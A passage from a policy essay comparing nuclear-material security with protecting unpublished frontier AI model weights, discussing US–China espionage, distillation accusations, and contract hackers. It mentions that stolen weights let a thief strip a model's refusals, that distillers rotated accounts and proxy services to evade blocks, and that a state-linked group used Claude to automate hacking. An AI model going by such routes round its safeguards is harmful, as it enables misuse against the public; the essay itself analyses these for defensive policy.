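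The convention covers only civilian material, and the summits also concentrated on it. This focus made agreement easier because no government had to open its weapons complex, but it left out military stocks, which hold more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material.

### Why spying ended some cooperation and not the rest

Four things helped rivals to cooperate, and few of the cases had them all.

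| Case | Who paid | What caused alarm | Did the experts know each other? | What the help could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALs for the Soviet Union | almost no cost | fear of unauthorised use | little | the idea of a lock |
| PALs for China (refused) | – | no single event | yes, by the 1990s | little for old locks, more for new ones |
| Russian weapons and material | mostly the United States | the Soviet collapse | yes, increasingly | some details of warheads and sites |
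| US–China laboratory exchanges | both, on a tiny budget | no single event | yes | protection methods and some facilities |
| Olympic security and the Beijing centre | both | 11 September 2001 and the Games | yes | civilian security methods |
| Ghana and Nigeria | mainly foreign donors | no single event | yes | a civilian reactor design |

American money mattered most in Russia, where unpaid guards were part of the danger. But the cooperation depended on Russia needing that money, and Moscow lost interest as the country grew richer. China never relied on American money as much, and needed experience more than money. The centre China paid for is still open.

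A frightening event made cooperation worth the political risk. If the Americans had ended their work in Russia in 1994, weapons there would have remained poorly guarded. Ending the exchanges with China in 1999 had no visible consequence. Hecker had seen lax security in Beijing, but there had been no known theft to alarm Congress.

Help that revealed few secrets could still benefit a rival. Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors most wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and did research, and that China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself to work in a similar way. An American critic could reasonably object to the contacts for this reason. But China could also learn these methods from open publications and from students returning from American universities, and it did most of the rebuilding after the exchanges ended.

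The Ames case and the Cox Report differed most clearly in who took the blame. Ames worked for the CIA, so his spying did not discredit the scientists working with Russia, whereas the Cox committee accused the same laboratories that were hosting Chinese visitors. Russia also had less to gain from American knowledge than China did, since the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China about 45, compared with America's 1,054. The Russian programme had been created jointly by a Democrat and a Republican, while the Chinese exchanges were a Clinton administration effort. According to Hecker, Republicans in Congress wanted to blame the administration's policy of engaging China for the loss of American technology.

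## What carries over from nuclear material to model weights

Highly enriched uranium and frontier weights are both very hard to make, and few organisations can make either. Unlike uranium, however, weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place. This undermines much of what worked for uranium, such as counting it and shipping it back to its supplier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI policy. It found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, partly because it shows which policies would fail.

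### A terabyte and 25 kilograms

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second can send the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. An insider could instead carry it out on a memory card that weighs less than a gram. Either way, the developer's own copy works as before.

The IAEA's threshold, which it calls a "significant quantity", is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, including an allowance for losses in manufacturing. At 90% enrichment, that is about 28 kilograms of metal, enough to fill a one-and-a-half-litre bottle. A thief could carry that too, but the owner could detect the theft by measuring what was left.

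To do this, a plant's operator compares its records with its stock:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 100 and ships 80. It should have 520 kilograms left, so if it finds only 495, a significant quantity is missing. The IAEA checks such accounts to catch governments that divert their own material, but the accounts can also reveal theft.

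The method works best for separate items, such as fuel assemblies, where the difference should be zero. Powders and liquids are harder to measure. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation). If such a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute in Podolsk, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in small amounts, which he hid within the losses the institute's accounts allowed.

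The same calculation cannot detect an unauthorised copy of a model. Suppose a developer starts with four authorised copies, makes two more and deletes one. It should have five, and it will count five whether or not a thief has made another.

Nuclear plants also use seals, cameras and radiation detectors at gates. If one of these indicates that someone has moved material, inspectors can find out by measuring the stock again. A developer that sees a suspicious transfer can't check this way, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. It has to rely on access records and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports RAND's suggestion that the size of the file may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice.

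The developer also has less time to respond to a theft than a nuclear facility does. The IAEA estimates that turning highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb parts takes seven to ten days, even with the equipment ready and the rest of the bomb already built. Uranium oxide would take one to three weeks. The agency uses these estimates to decide how quickly it must detect a loss. A thief with servers and working software ready could start using stolen weights within hours, so a monthly check would come too late.

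### Recovery, ageing and ownership

| Property | Highly enriched uranium | Unpublished frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | few states can enrich it | few companies can train them, but any holder can copy them |
| Effect of theft | the owner has less | the owner has as much as before |
| Signs of theft | missing stock, broken seals, radiation alarms | unusual access or traffic, or the thief's later activity |
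| Recovery | police can seize all of it | police can't be sure they have every copy |
| Ageing | stays usable for millions of years | the file stays usable, but newer models overtake it |
| Civilian use | limited, mostly in research reactors | the developer's main product |
| Owner | mostly governments | mostly private companies |

Police caught Smirnov by chance and recovered the uranium. If he had stolen weights, they could have seized his disk without knowing whether he had already sold a copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

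Ageing is the one property of weights that clearly helps those guarding them. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks held, after a year new models would handle tasks about six times as long as a stolen model could, and defenders could use them to find and fix weaknesses. A developer might therefore need to guard each model closely for only a few years. Ageing helps less against biological misuse, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus can still do so after a better model appears.

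Civilian use makes weights harder to protect than nuclear material. A research reactor can usually switch to uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, as those in Ghana and Nigeria did. The nearest equivalent would be to train a model without dangerous biological knowledge, so that a stolen copy would be less useful to terrorists. This would work less well against cyberattacks, which rely on the programming skills that customers pay for. A government can also lock surplus uranium in a vault, whereas a developer has to keep its weights on running servers to serve customers.

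A company that owns model weights has a commercial reason to guard them, but neither government can offer the other access to the company's security staff as easily as Washington offered the expertise of its own weapons laboratories. The government would first need the company's consent or a law compelling the company to cooperate.

### Zheng's three pillars

Zheng argues that nuclear non-proliferation has worked against terrorists because materials and technology are strictly controlled, states have a duty to regulate the people and firms under their jurisdiction, and the major powers share a norm that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He says this experience "cannot be directly transplanted" to AI, which is cheap to use, commercial and widely available. But unpublished frontier weights are much less widely available than AI in general.

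Material controls work for weights only until a copy leaks. Before that, guarding a few copies at known sites is much like guarding uranium. Nuclear controls can survive a few small failures, because a group that steals five kilograms of highly enriched uranium still needs about 23 more for a significant quantity, and each further theft is another chance to catch it. But a group with one copy of a model needs no second theft, and it can supply every other group.

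Duties on states carry over better, because a government can regulate a company whatever the company holds. Zheng notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was aimed mainly at states, and that it constrained terrorists indirectly, as governments came to regulate institutions, businesses and individuals. His account is more accurate than that of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which credits the treaty with uniting the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists. The United States and China could each require their developers to meet a security standard and report thefts. Washington tried one such control in January 2025, when the Biden administration restricted exports of the unpublished weights of the largest models, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

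Such duties would need to bind far fewer governments at first than the nuclear rules did, since nearly all frontier weights belong to companies in two countries. Checking compliance without revealing each country's defences to the other is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one model from finance, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's performance without a formal treaty. A reviewer could check that a country has suitable laws and enforces them without inspecting any company's network. That would be weak evidence that the weights are safe, but more than either government has now.

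Governments could easily declare a norm against AI terrorism, and China's 2023 initiative already comes close, but it would be harder to make the norm as clear as the nuclear one. No private group has a legitimate reason to hold a nuclear weapon, whereas private companies make frontier models and some publish the weights. A norm about weights would therefore have to condemn theft or harmful use rather than private possession. Condemning theft would be awkward for governments that steal weights or might want to. Hatz also finds that scholars often point to the lack of an agreement on AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. The norm could still discourage states from sheltering or supplying a gang with a stolen model, but it would do little to deter the gang itself.

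### What could take the place of uranium

O'Hanlon thinks AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories lack the "large, distinctive physical footprints" that make arms control more straightforward. That is true of a thief running a stolen model, who might need only two servers drawing about 20 kilowatts, but not of the largest data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of an Amazon campus with a capacity of 960 megawatts, or 48,000 times as much power. Satellites can detect the heat from such a site, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that observers cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone. A government can therefore use large footprints to help find where its rival trains models, but not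 to find a gang running a stolen one.

Many writers compare uranium with chips rather than weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens chips and data centres to uranium and enrichment plants in an appendix, because both need large investments, have measurable quality and can serve safe or harmful purposes. Chips also suit nuclear-style accounting because each is a separate item a registry could track from factory to disposal. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so tracking would start at only a few sites.

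But controlling chips does more to limit who can train a frontier model than who can run a stolen one. Thieves might need only 16 of the millions of chips in use, and could rent them from a legitimate data centre, where a registry would show nothing wrong. The data centre's customer checks would be more likely to catch them, but the thieves could split their rentals among several providers, as money launderers split deposits to avoid reporting limits, or buy their own servers.

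A chip regime would also be hard for China to accept, because Beijing would probably see a joint registry as a way to enforce American export controls. Hatz reports a similar explanation for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Measures aimed at staff might also carry over, since a gang needs engineers to run a model and may need an insider to steal it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. AI engineers are already well paid and work for many companies, so a similar programme would make little sense for most of them, and neither government could track them all. Vetting the few dozen people who can access a particular model's weights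 is much more practical.

The closest equivalent to a store of uranium is the small set of places that hold usable copies of the weights. Encryption can keep that set small. If a developer encrypts its weights and keeps the keys inside particular chips, a thief who copies the file can't run it. He would have to extract a key or attack the chips while they were using the weights, so protecting the weights becomes partly a matter of physical security, as it is with uranium. This protection is imperfect because such chips can leak secrets through their power use, and their makers generally don't claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks. It also works only if the developer keeps every unencrypted copy off ordinary machines.

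### Biological, chemical and cyber comparisons

Germs resemble weights more closely than uranium does because they can be copied. A laboratory worker can take a tiny sample of bacteria and grow more, and the laboratory can replace what he took. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with legitimate access to the source flask, but he died before prosecutors charged him. Weighing flasks would do little to stop an insider, so American rules for dangerous germs concentrate on registering laboratories and vetting their staff. That is also the more promising approach for weights. The comparison helps less with international checks because, as O'Hanlon notes, countries have failed to agree on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

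The Chemical Weapons Convention is more useful on that point. It sorts chemicals by risk and allows inspectors into private factories, including at short notice when one member suspects another of a violation. The United States and China both belong to it, so each has already accepted international inspection of some of its companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an argument that the convention's controls on ingredients offer a strong precedent for controlling chips, which also have many ordinary uses. The inspections are more relevant to weights. But chemical inspectors can test samples for banned substances, and inspectors at an AI laboratory would have no comparable test to prove that nobody had copied the model.

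Stolen hacking tools are the closest match for the theft of weights. The National Security Agency still had its tools after thieves copied them, and it couldn't recall the copies once they were online. Governments have had little success controlling digital goods like these. In the 1990s, American export controls failed to stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad, and the US government had relaxed most of them by 2000. But that software was useful to almost everyone, and many programmers could write it. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so controls on weights have a better chance of working, provided they prevent the first leak.

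After a leak, public health may be the best guide. Qi Haotian points to the networks through which governments, laboratories and companies warn one another of disease outbreaks, though he does not think AI policy can simply copy them. Health officials try to find out quickly where a virus is spreading and protect the people most at risk, because they don't expect to recover every copy. If a developer promptly reported the theft of a model skilled at hacking, banks and hospitals in both countries could repair their most exposed systems before the thief attacked.

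## How spying and copying between the two states undermine trust

A warning about a stolen model helps only if the government that receives it takes it seriously. The United States and China have spied on each other for decades, and many of their recent accusations concern AI. The accusations vary in what the accused supposedly took and in the strength of the evidence. For example, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while an agency's statement may rest on intelligence that the public can't inspect.

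| Accusation | What the accused allegedly took | Best public support |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding copied Google's files | chip designs and data-centre software | a jury's verdict, which a judge partly overturned |
| Six Chinese companies distilled American models | the models' answers | a statement by three US agencies |
| A group linked to the Chinese state used Claude for hacking | data from some of about 30 targets | a report by Anthropic |
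| A Chinese agent cultivated Nvidia's chief executive | unknown; a related inquiry concerns chips | press reports citing unnamed officials |
| The US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into Huawei | emails and source code | leaked NSA documents |
| The NSA broke into Chinese research institutes | technical data | statements by Chinese agencies |

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, while in talks to join a Chinese start-up, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. He later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They could help a company build a data centre for training models, but they would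 not let anyone run Google's models.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended this while copying the files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding did apply to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard, but that was in late 2023, months after the copying, as The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports.

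On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction. For now, the court record supports the claim that Ding stole to benefit a private business, but not that he stole to benefit the Chinese state.

The US government went further than the court on 19 October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to it. According to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The department did not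 have to prove its claim to a jury, so the sanctions are weaker evidence than the surviving convictions. China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the second model's abilities without taking its weights. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

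According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, starting in late 2024 or earlier. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests and hide the customer's location. When an American company blocked one route, automated systems switched to another.

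The agencies say this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not explain the basis for this judgement in their summary. Awareness is a weaker charge than direction or support, since a government can know that companies are breaking an American company's terms of use without asking them to.

Some of the dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The apparent error is a reason to treat the advisory's details with caution, but it does not clear DeepSeek.

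The charge against Moonshot is also disputed. The agencies say it used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), an opinion essay, objects that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5. That would be far too little time to collect the data and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3, and a developer can add distilled data in the last stages of training. The timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 was the main source of K3's ability, but Moonshot could still have used it to improve the model.

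China called the agencies' accusation "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Months earlier, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao had defended distillation more than denied it, describing it as a widely used technique of uncertain legal status that American companies had also used on one another.

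The companies quite plausibly distilled American models, since distillation is cheap and American developers can see the suspicious accounts. The agencies' larger claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, is harder to accept. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that every lab would already be at the frontier if copying outputs were enough.

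Chinese users have also exploited American models as tools, without trying to copy them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it suspected of links to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate spying on about 30 organisations.

### The allegations about Nvidia

The Nvidia case has the weakest public evidence. On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that US intelligence officials believed the Chinese government had recruited Alice Huang to spy on Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, and possibly to influence policy. Alice Huang, who is not related to him, was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang resigned in November amid reports that the two had had an affair. NPR had not confirmed the spying allegation when it published *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal*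 (2026), and China's foreign ministry called the allegation baseless and part of a smear campaign.

US Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that neither his department nor the director of the FBI had concluded whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy, according to Yeni Şafak's *DOJ has yet to determine whether Alice Huang is a Chinese spy*. *The New York Times* later reported that she had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 to autumn 2026. Contact alone would not show that she was working for him. After that report, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that she and her company were still under investigation, according to Business Today's *Alice Huang reportedly contacted Chinese intelligence for over a year*.

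On the day it opened its own investigation, and so before it had any findings, Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's confidential information or national security. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reports that American authorities are investigating a more concrete allegation, that Megaspeed helped smuggle restricted AI chips into China. One Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of equipment in about a year, and unnamed sources told the *Financial Times* that many of the chips ended up in China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Smuggled chips would help Chinese developers train and run their own models, but would not give them anyone else's weights.

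### China's accusations against the United States

Chinese accusations mostly concern break-ins at companies and research institutes. The best-supported one rests on NSA files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. The files, which newspapers published in March 2014, showed that the NSA had entered the network of the telecommunications company Huawei and obtained emails and source code. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to spy on Huawei's customers abroad through the company's equipment.

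Later accusations rely on Chinese agencies' own statements. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In December 2024 another Chinese agency said suspected American intelligence hackers had stolen trade secrets from two technology organisations. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time. No court has tested the evidence, and none of these accusations concerns AI model weights.

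American officials have long said that the United States spies for national security and does not steal secrets to help companies. Presidents Obama and Xi relied on that distinction in 2015, when each promised not to support hacking for commercial gain. The distinction works poorly for frontier AI because a model is both a commercial product and a military asset. According to a press report cited in the opinion essay, by June 2026 the NSA was preparing to use Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations. If Chinese spies stole Mythos, Beijing could describe the theft as ordinary military espionage.

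### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

No state stole frontier weights in any of the cases above or in either of the leaks that RAND counted. Gladstone AI believes that Chinese intelligence operations probably already have access to the weights of American models, but this is an assessment, not a documented theft.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Even a developer that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. American and Chinese negotiators may therefore know of undisclosed thefts.

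### Why copying answers differs from stealing weights

A company that distils a model uses the service the developer sells, so it doesn't need to break into the developer's network. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the model's answers to suspected distillers, and share information with other AI and cloud companies. Protecting the weights from being copied by an employee requires different measures, such as keeping fewer copies, which wouldn't prevent distillation.

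Limits on outgoing data hinder weight theft more than distillation. If a data centre could send out only 100,000 tokens a second, a thief hiding the weights in 1% of that traffic would need years to get them out. A distiller who bought the same 1% would get ten billion tokens in 116 days through the data centre's normal service.

Distillation is also much less useful to terrorists than stolen weights. The distiller still needs a base model, chips and engineers to train the copy. If the developer's safeguards work, the distiller can't collect answers about weapons, whereas someone who steals the weights can remove the model's refusals. Distillation can still help terrorists indirectly if a company publishes a model it improved this way. American officials have fair reason to worry about this, but preventing it would mean limiting what companies publish, a much larger demand than asking them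 to guard unpublished weights.

Treating distillation and the theft of weights as one offence would make an agreement about terrorists harder to reach. If both governments promised to prosecute "model theft" and the term included distillation, Beijing would be promising to prosecute Alibaba and DeepSeek. Beijing could agree to a definition that covered only copying unpublished weights without permission, without giving up anything its companies openly do.

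Before the September talks, the opinion essay listed three expected agenda items: joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, a plan for laboratories to police themselves and share threat data, and the distillation complaint. It warned that the complaint could spoil talks on the other two, which concern dangers to both countries. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could take up distillation once the two sides trusted each other more.

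Keeping the subjects apart will be difficult. Terrorists could use transfer stations too, so both countries would be safer if these services had to check their customers, but Chinese AI companies would then lose one of their routes to American models. American developers also have reason not to tell Chinese authorities how they detect suspicious accounts, because distillers could use that information to avoid detection.

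### The sceptics on both sides

American sceptics doubt that any Chinese partner can be independent of the state. CNAS argues that the Chinese Communist Party erases the boundaries between the state, the military and private companies, and treats AI as a tool of statecraft. If so, anything an American laboratory told a Chinese one about protecting weights could reach Chinese intelligence. The Ding ruling only partly answers this concern, because the judge was deciding what Ding knew and intended, while CNAS is concerned with what the party can later demand from a company.

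Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, applied a similar argument to the talks. He told Semafor after the May summit that China might not be "a trustworthy partner" and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. But Andy Kim, another Democrat, was open to talks if he could see the details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

Many Chinese experts and officials have the opposite fear, that American safety proposals are a trap to hold China back. Xiao argues, without using the word "trap", that slowing competitors has become as important to Washington as staying ahead, and she warns against letting security narratives become "tools of exclusion" that decide who gets access to advanced AI. American statements give this view some support. Bessent said he wanted to put American values into the protocol and then spread it to the world. When Dario Amodei,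 Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower development on safety grounds, he also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

The suspicion is much more reasonable for some proposals than for others. Limits on chips or on publishing weights would burden Chinese developers more than American ones, because Chinese companies are short of chips and often publish their models. A requirement to guard unpublished weights would apply to companies in both countries and would, if anything, burden the Americans more, since they keep more of their best models closed.

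### Cooperating without trust

The usual reply to both groups is that rivals can guard against a third party while still spying on each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that the proposed notification mechanism requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. The nuclear cases partly support him, since Washington and Moscow kept cooperating on nuclear security after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames.

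How much trust a government needs depends on what it must risk. Suppose it receives a warning that a gang is running a stolen model. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, L the net amount it saves by acting on a true warning, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (L + C)

If L is $100 million and checking a false alarm costs $1 million, the government should act even if p, the chance that the warning is true, is only 1%. If acting on a false warning would cost $100 million, for example by forcing the developer to shut down its service, p must exceed 50%. If the response would reveal $300 million worth of secrets to the rival, p must exceed 75%. These amounts are invented, but they show why even hostile governments can exchange simple warnings, while joint investigations or laboratory visits are much harder.

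The two governments have kept talking despite the accusations. Their officials met in New York 12 days after the distillation advisory, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a week after Nvidia announced its chief executive's resignation. But the talks have produced so little that they offer little evidence of whether cooperation on security can survive a scandal.

The reply could fail if either government used the channel for spying, for instance by sending a false warning and watching how the other side's laboratories respond. A few such cases would lower p for every later warning. The channel would also fail if nobody answered it. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

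Domestic politics could end the cooperation even if neither side abused it, as happened after the Cox Report. NPR expects Democrats to investigate the Nvidia affair when they take control of Congress in January 2027. If Chinese spies then stole a laboratory's weights, members of Congress might blame the dialogue, even if it played no part in the theft.

The reply also assumes that governments keep what they steal away from terrorists and criminals. If a hacker working for the Chinese government copied an American model and sold it to a gang, state spying would have caused the leak that both countries wanted to prevent. Washington would then have little reason to treat Chinese espionage and criminal theft as separate problems.

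## Contract hackers who work for the state and for themselves

Contract hackers break into computers for a government without being on its staff, and many also sell what they steal to other customers. American prosecutors describe an industry of them in China, and Russian intelligence officers have used criminals similarly. The same hacker can switch between being a state and a non-state actor during a single theft.

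### How Chinese agencies buy stolen data

The best-documented company in this market is i-Soon, formally Anxun Information Technology. In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of its internal files online, including contracts and staff chats. According to SecurityWeek, the files showed how Chinese authorities spied on dissidents abroad, hacked other countries and spread pro-Beijing messages on social media. They listed a price of $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry.

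In March 2025 the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. The company's main customers were that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, and that it charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It also sold hacking tools and taught police officers to hack without its help. Its revenue came to tens of millions of dollars.

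Sometimes an official asked i-Soon to break into a specific target, and at other times i-Soon's staff chose the target and looked for a buyer afterwards. Hackers who work on speculation this way break into far more systems than any ministry asked for. They also end up with data that no ministry wants, and according to the Justice Department they often sell it to someone else.

The department charged two more men on the same day, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. Their case shows that stolen data can pass through more than one seller. Yin stole data, and Zhou sold some of it through i-Soon. Only some of their customers had links to the Chinese government or military. Yin wrote to a colleague that he hoped to "break into a big target" and earn enough to buy a car, according to Schneier on Security's *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (2025). American officials also link him to the break-in at the US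 Treasury in late 2024.

All 12 defendants were at large when the department announced the charges, and a trial is unlikely while they stay in China. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "smear" (Tucker and Kang, 2025, *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*). No court has tested the evidence, but the leaked files independently support the central claim that i-Soon hacked for Chinese agencies.

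### Hackers who also steal for themselves

Several members of the hacking group that security researchers call APT41 worked for the company Chengdu 404. In September 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against five Chinese men and two Malaysians. Three of the men had allegedly broken into hundreds of companies and other organisations to steal identities, hold systems to ransom and mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Others had allegedly stolen credits and other items from video-game companies to sell, according to The Standard's *Sichuan hackers linked to spying on HK activists*.

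The Standard notes that the indictments did not identify a strong official connection. But prosecutors quoted Jiang Lizhi, a hacker at Chengdu 404, boasting in 2012 that the Ministry of State Security protected him. He indicated that the group was safe as long as it did not hack inside China. The boast is weak evidence by itself, because a hacker may exaggerate his connections. In 2019, however, the security company FireEye reported that APT41 did most of its spying during the Chinese working day and often attacked games companies at night, a pattern that fits his claim better than it fits chance.

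In December 2022 the US Secret Service said that APT41 had stolen at least $20 million in American pandemic relief. Nobody has shown publicly whether a Chinese official ordered the theft or knew of it. If the same people stole AI weights, it could be equally hard to tell whether they did it for the state or for themselves.

Malaysian police arrested the two Malaysians in 2020, but the five Chinese defendants are not known to have stood trial. The companies in this market also do business with one another. Chengdu 404, for example, sued i-Soon in 2023 over a software contract. Stolen weights might therefore pass through several firms before reaching a ministry, and any of those firms could keep a copy.

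### A hacker who took orders

Xu Zewei's alleged work was much more closely supervised than Yin's. He worked for the Shanghai company Powerock, and officers of the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau told him what to steal, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. On 19 February 2020, Xu confirmed to an officer that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later, an officer told him to target the mailboxes of particular scientists studying COVID-19, and Xu later reported that he had their contents.

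From late 2020 Xu and others allegedly exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, as part of a campaign known as Hafnium, which compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. The hackers left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely, and hundreds were still on American computers at the end of March 2021. So even a closely supervised contractor can leave a victim exposed after he has finished. If he left a web shell at an AI laboratory, a gang might find it and use it to get in.

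Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026 to face nine counts. His lawyer in Italy had said that he was a victim of mistaken identity. Xu remained in custody after his first court appearance in Houston, pending a detention hearing on 30 April, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. No verdict is publicly known. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large, and in October the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker*). Greig calls Xu an "official", although prosecutors say he worked for a private company and took orders from intelligence officers.

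### Criminals in Russia

The Russian authorities have long tolerated criminal hackers who leave Russian victims alone, and some have hired them. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with paying criminals to break into Yahoo accounts. One of them, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States. While working for the FSB, he allegedly also used his access to Yahoo to search users' email for credit card and gift card numbers to use himself. His co-defendant Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada, pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence, but Belan has never faced trial.

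Belan's case is the closest precedent for a contractor exploiting a state operation for his own profit. The officers wanted the contents of certain accounts and apparently did not stop him from taking more. A contractor who broke into an AI laboratory to read its research plans could likewise copy the weights.

### The American executive who sold to Russia

Peter Williams was a manager at Trenchant, the L3Harris division that makes zero-day exploits, tools that attack flaws a program's maker does not yet know about. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole eight of the division's products and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He did this without the US government's orders or approval.

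Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied the code to a portable drive, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that could identify him or his employer, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a broker had some of its code, it had Williams oversee the internal investigation. He signed his last sale, for $500,000, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft.

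Williams sold the stolen code under formal contracts. The first was for about $240,000, and a later one promised $2 million. The buyer paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and the rest over time if it kept working. In one case, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month. A buyer of stolen weights would probably want similar terms, since it may need help running an unfamiliar model.

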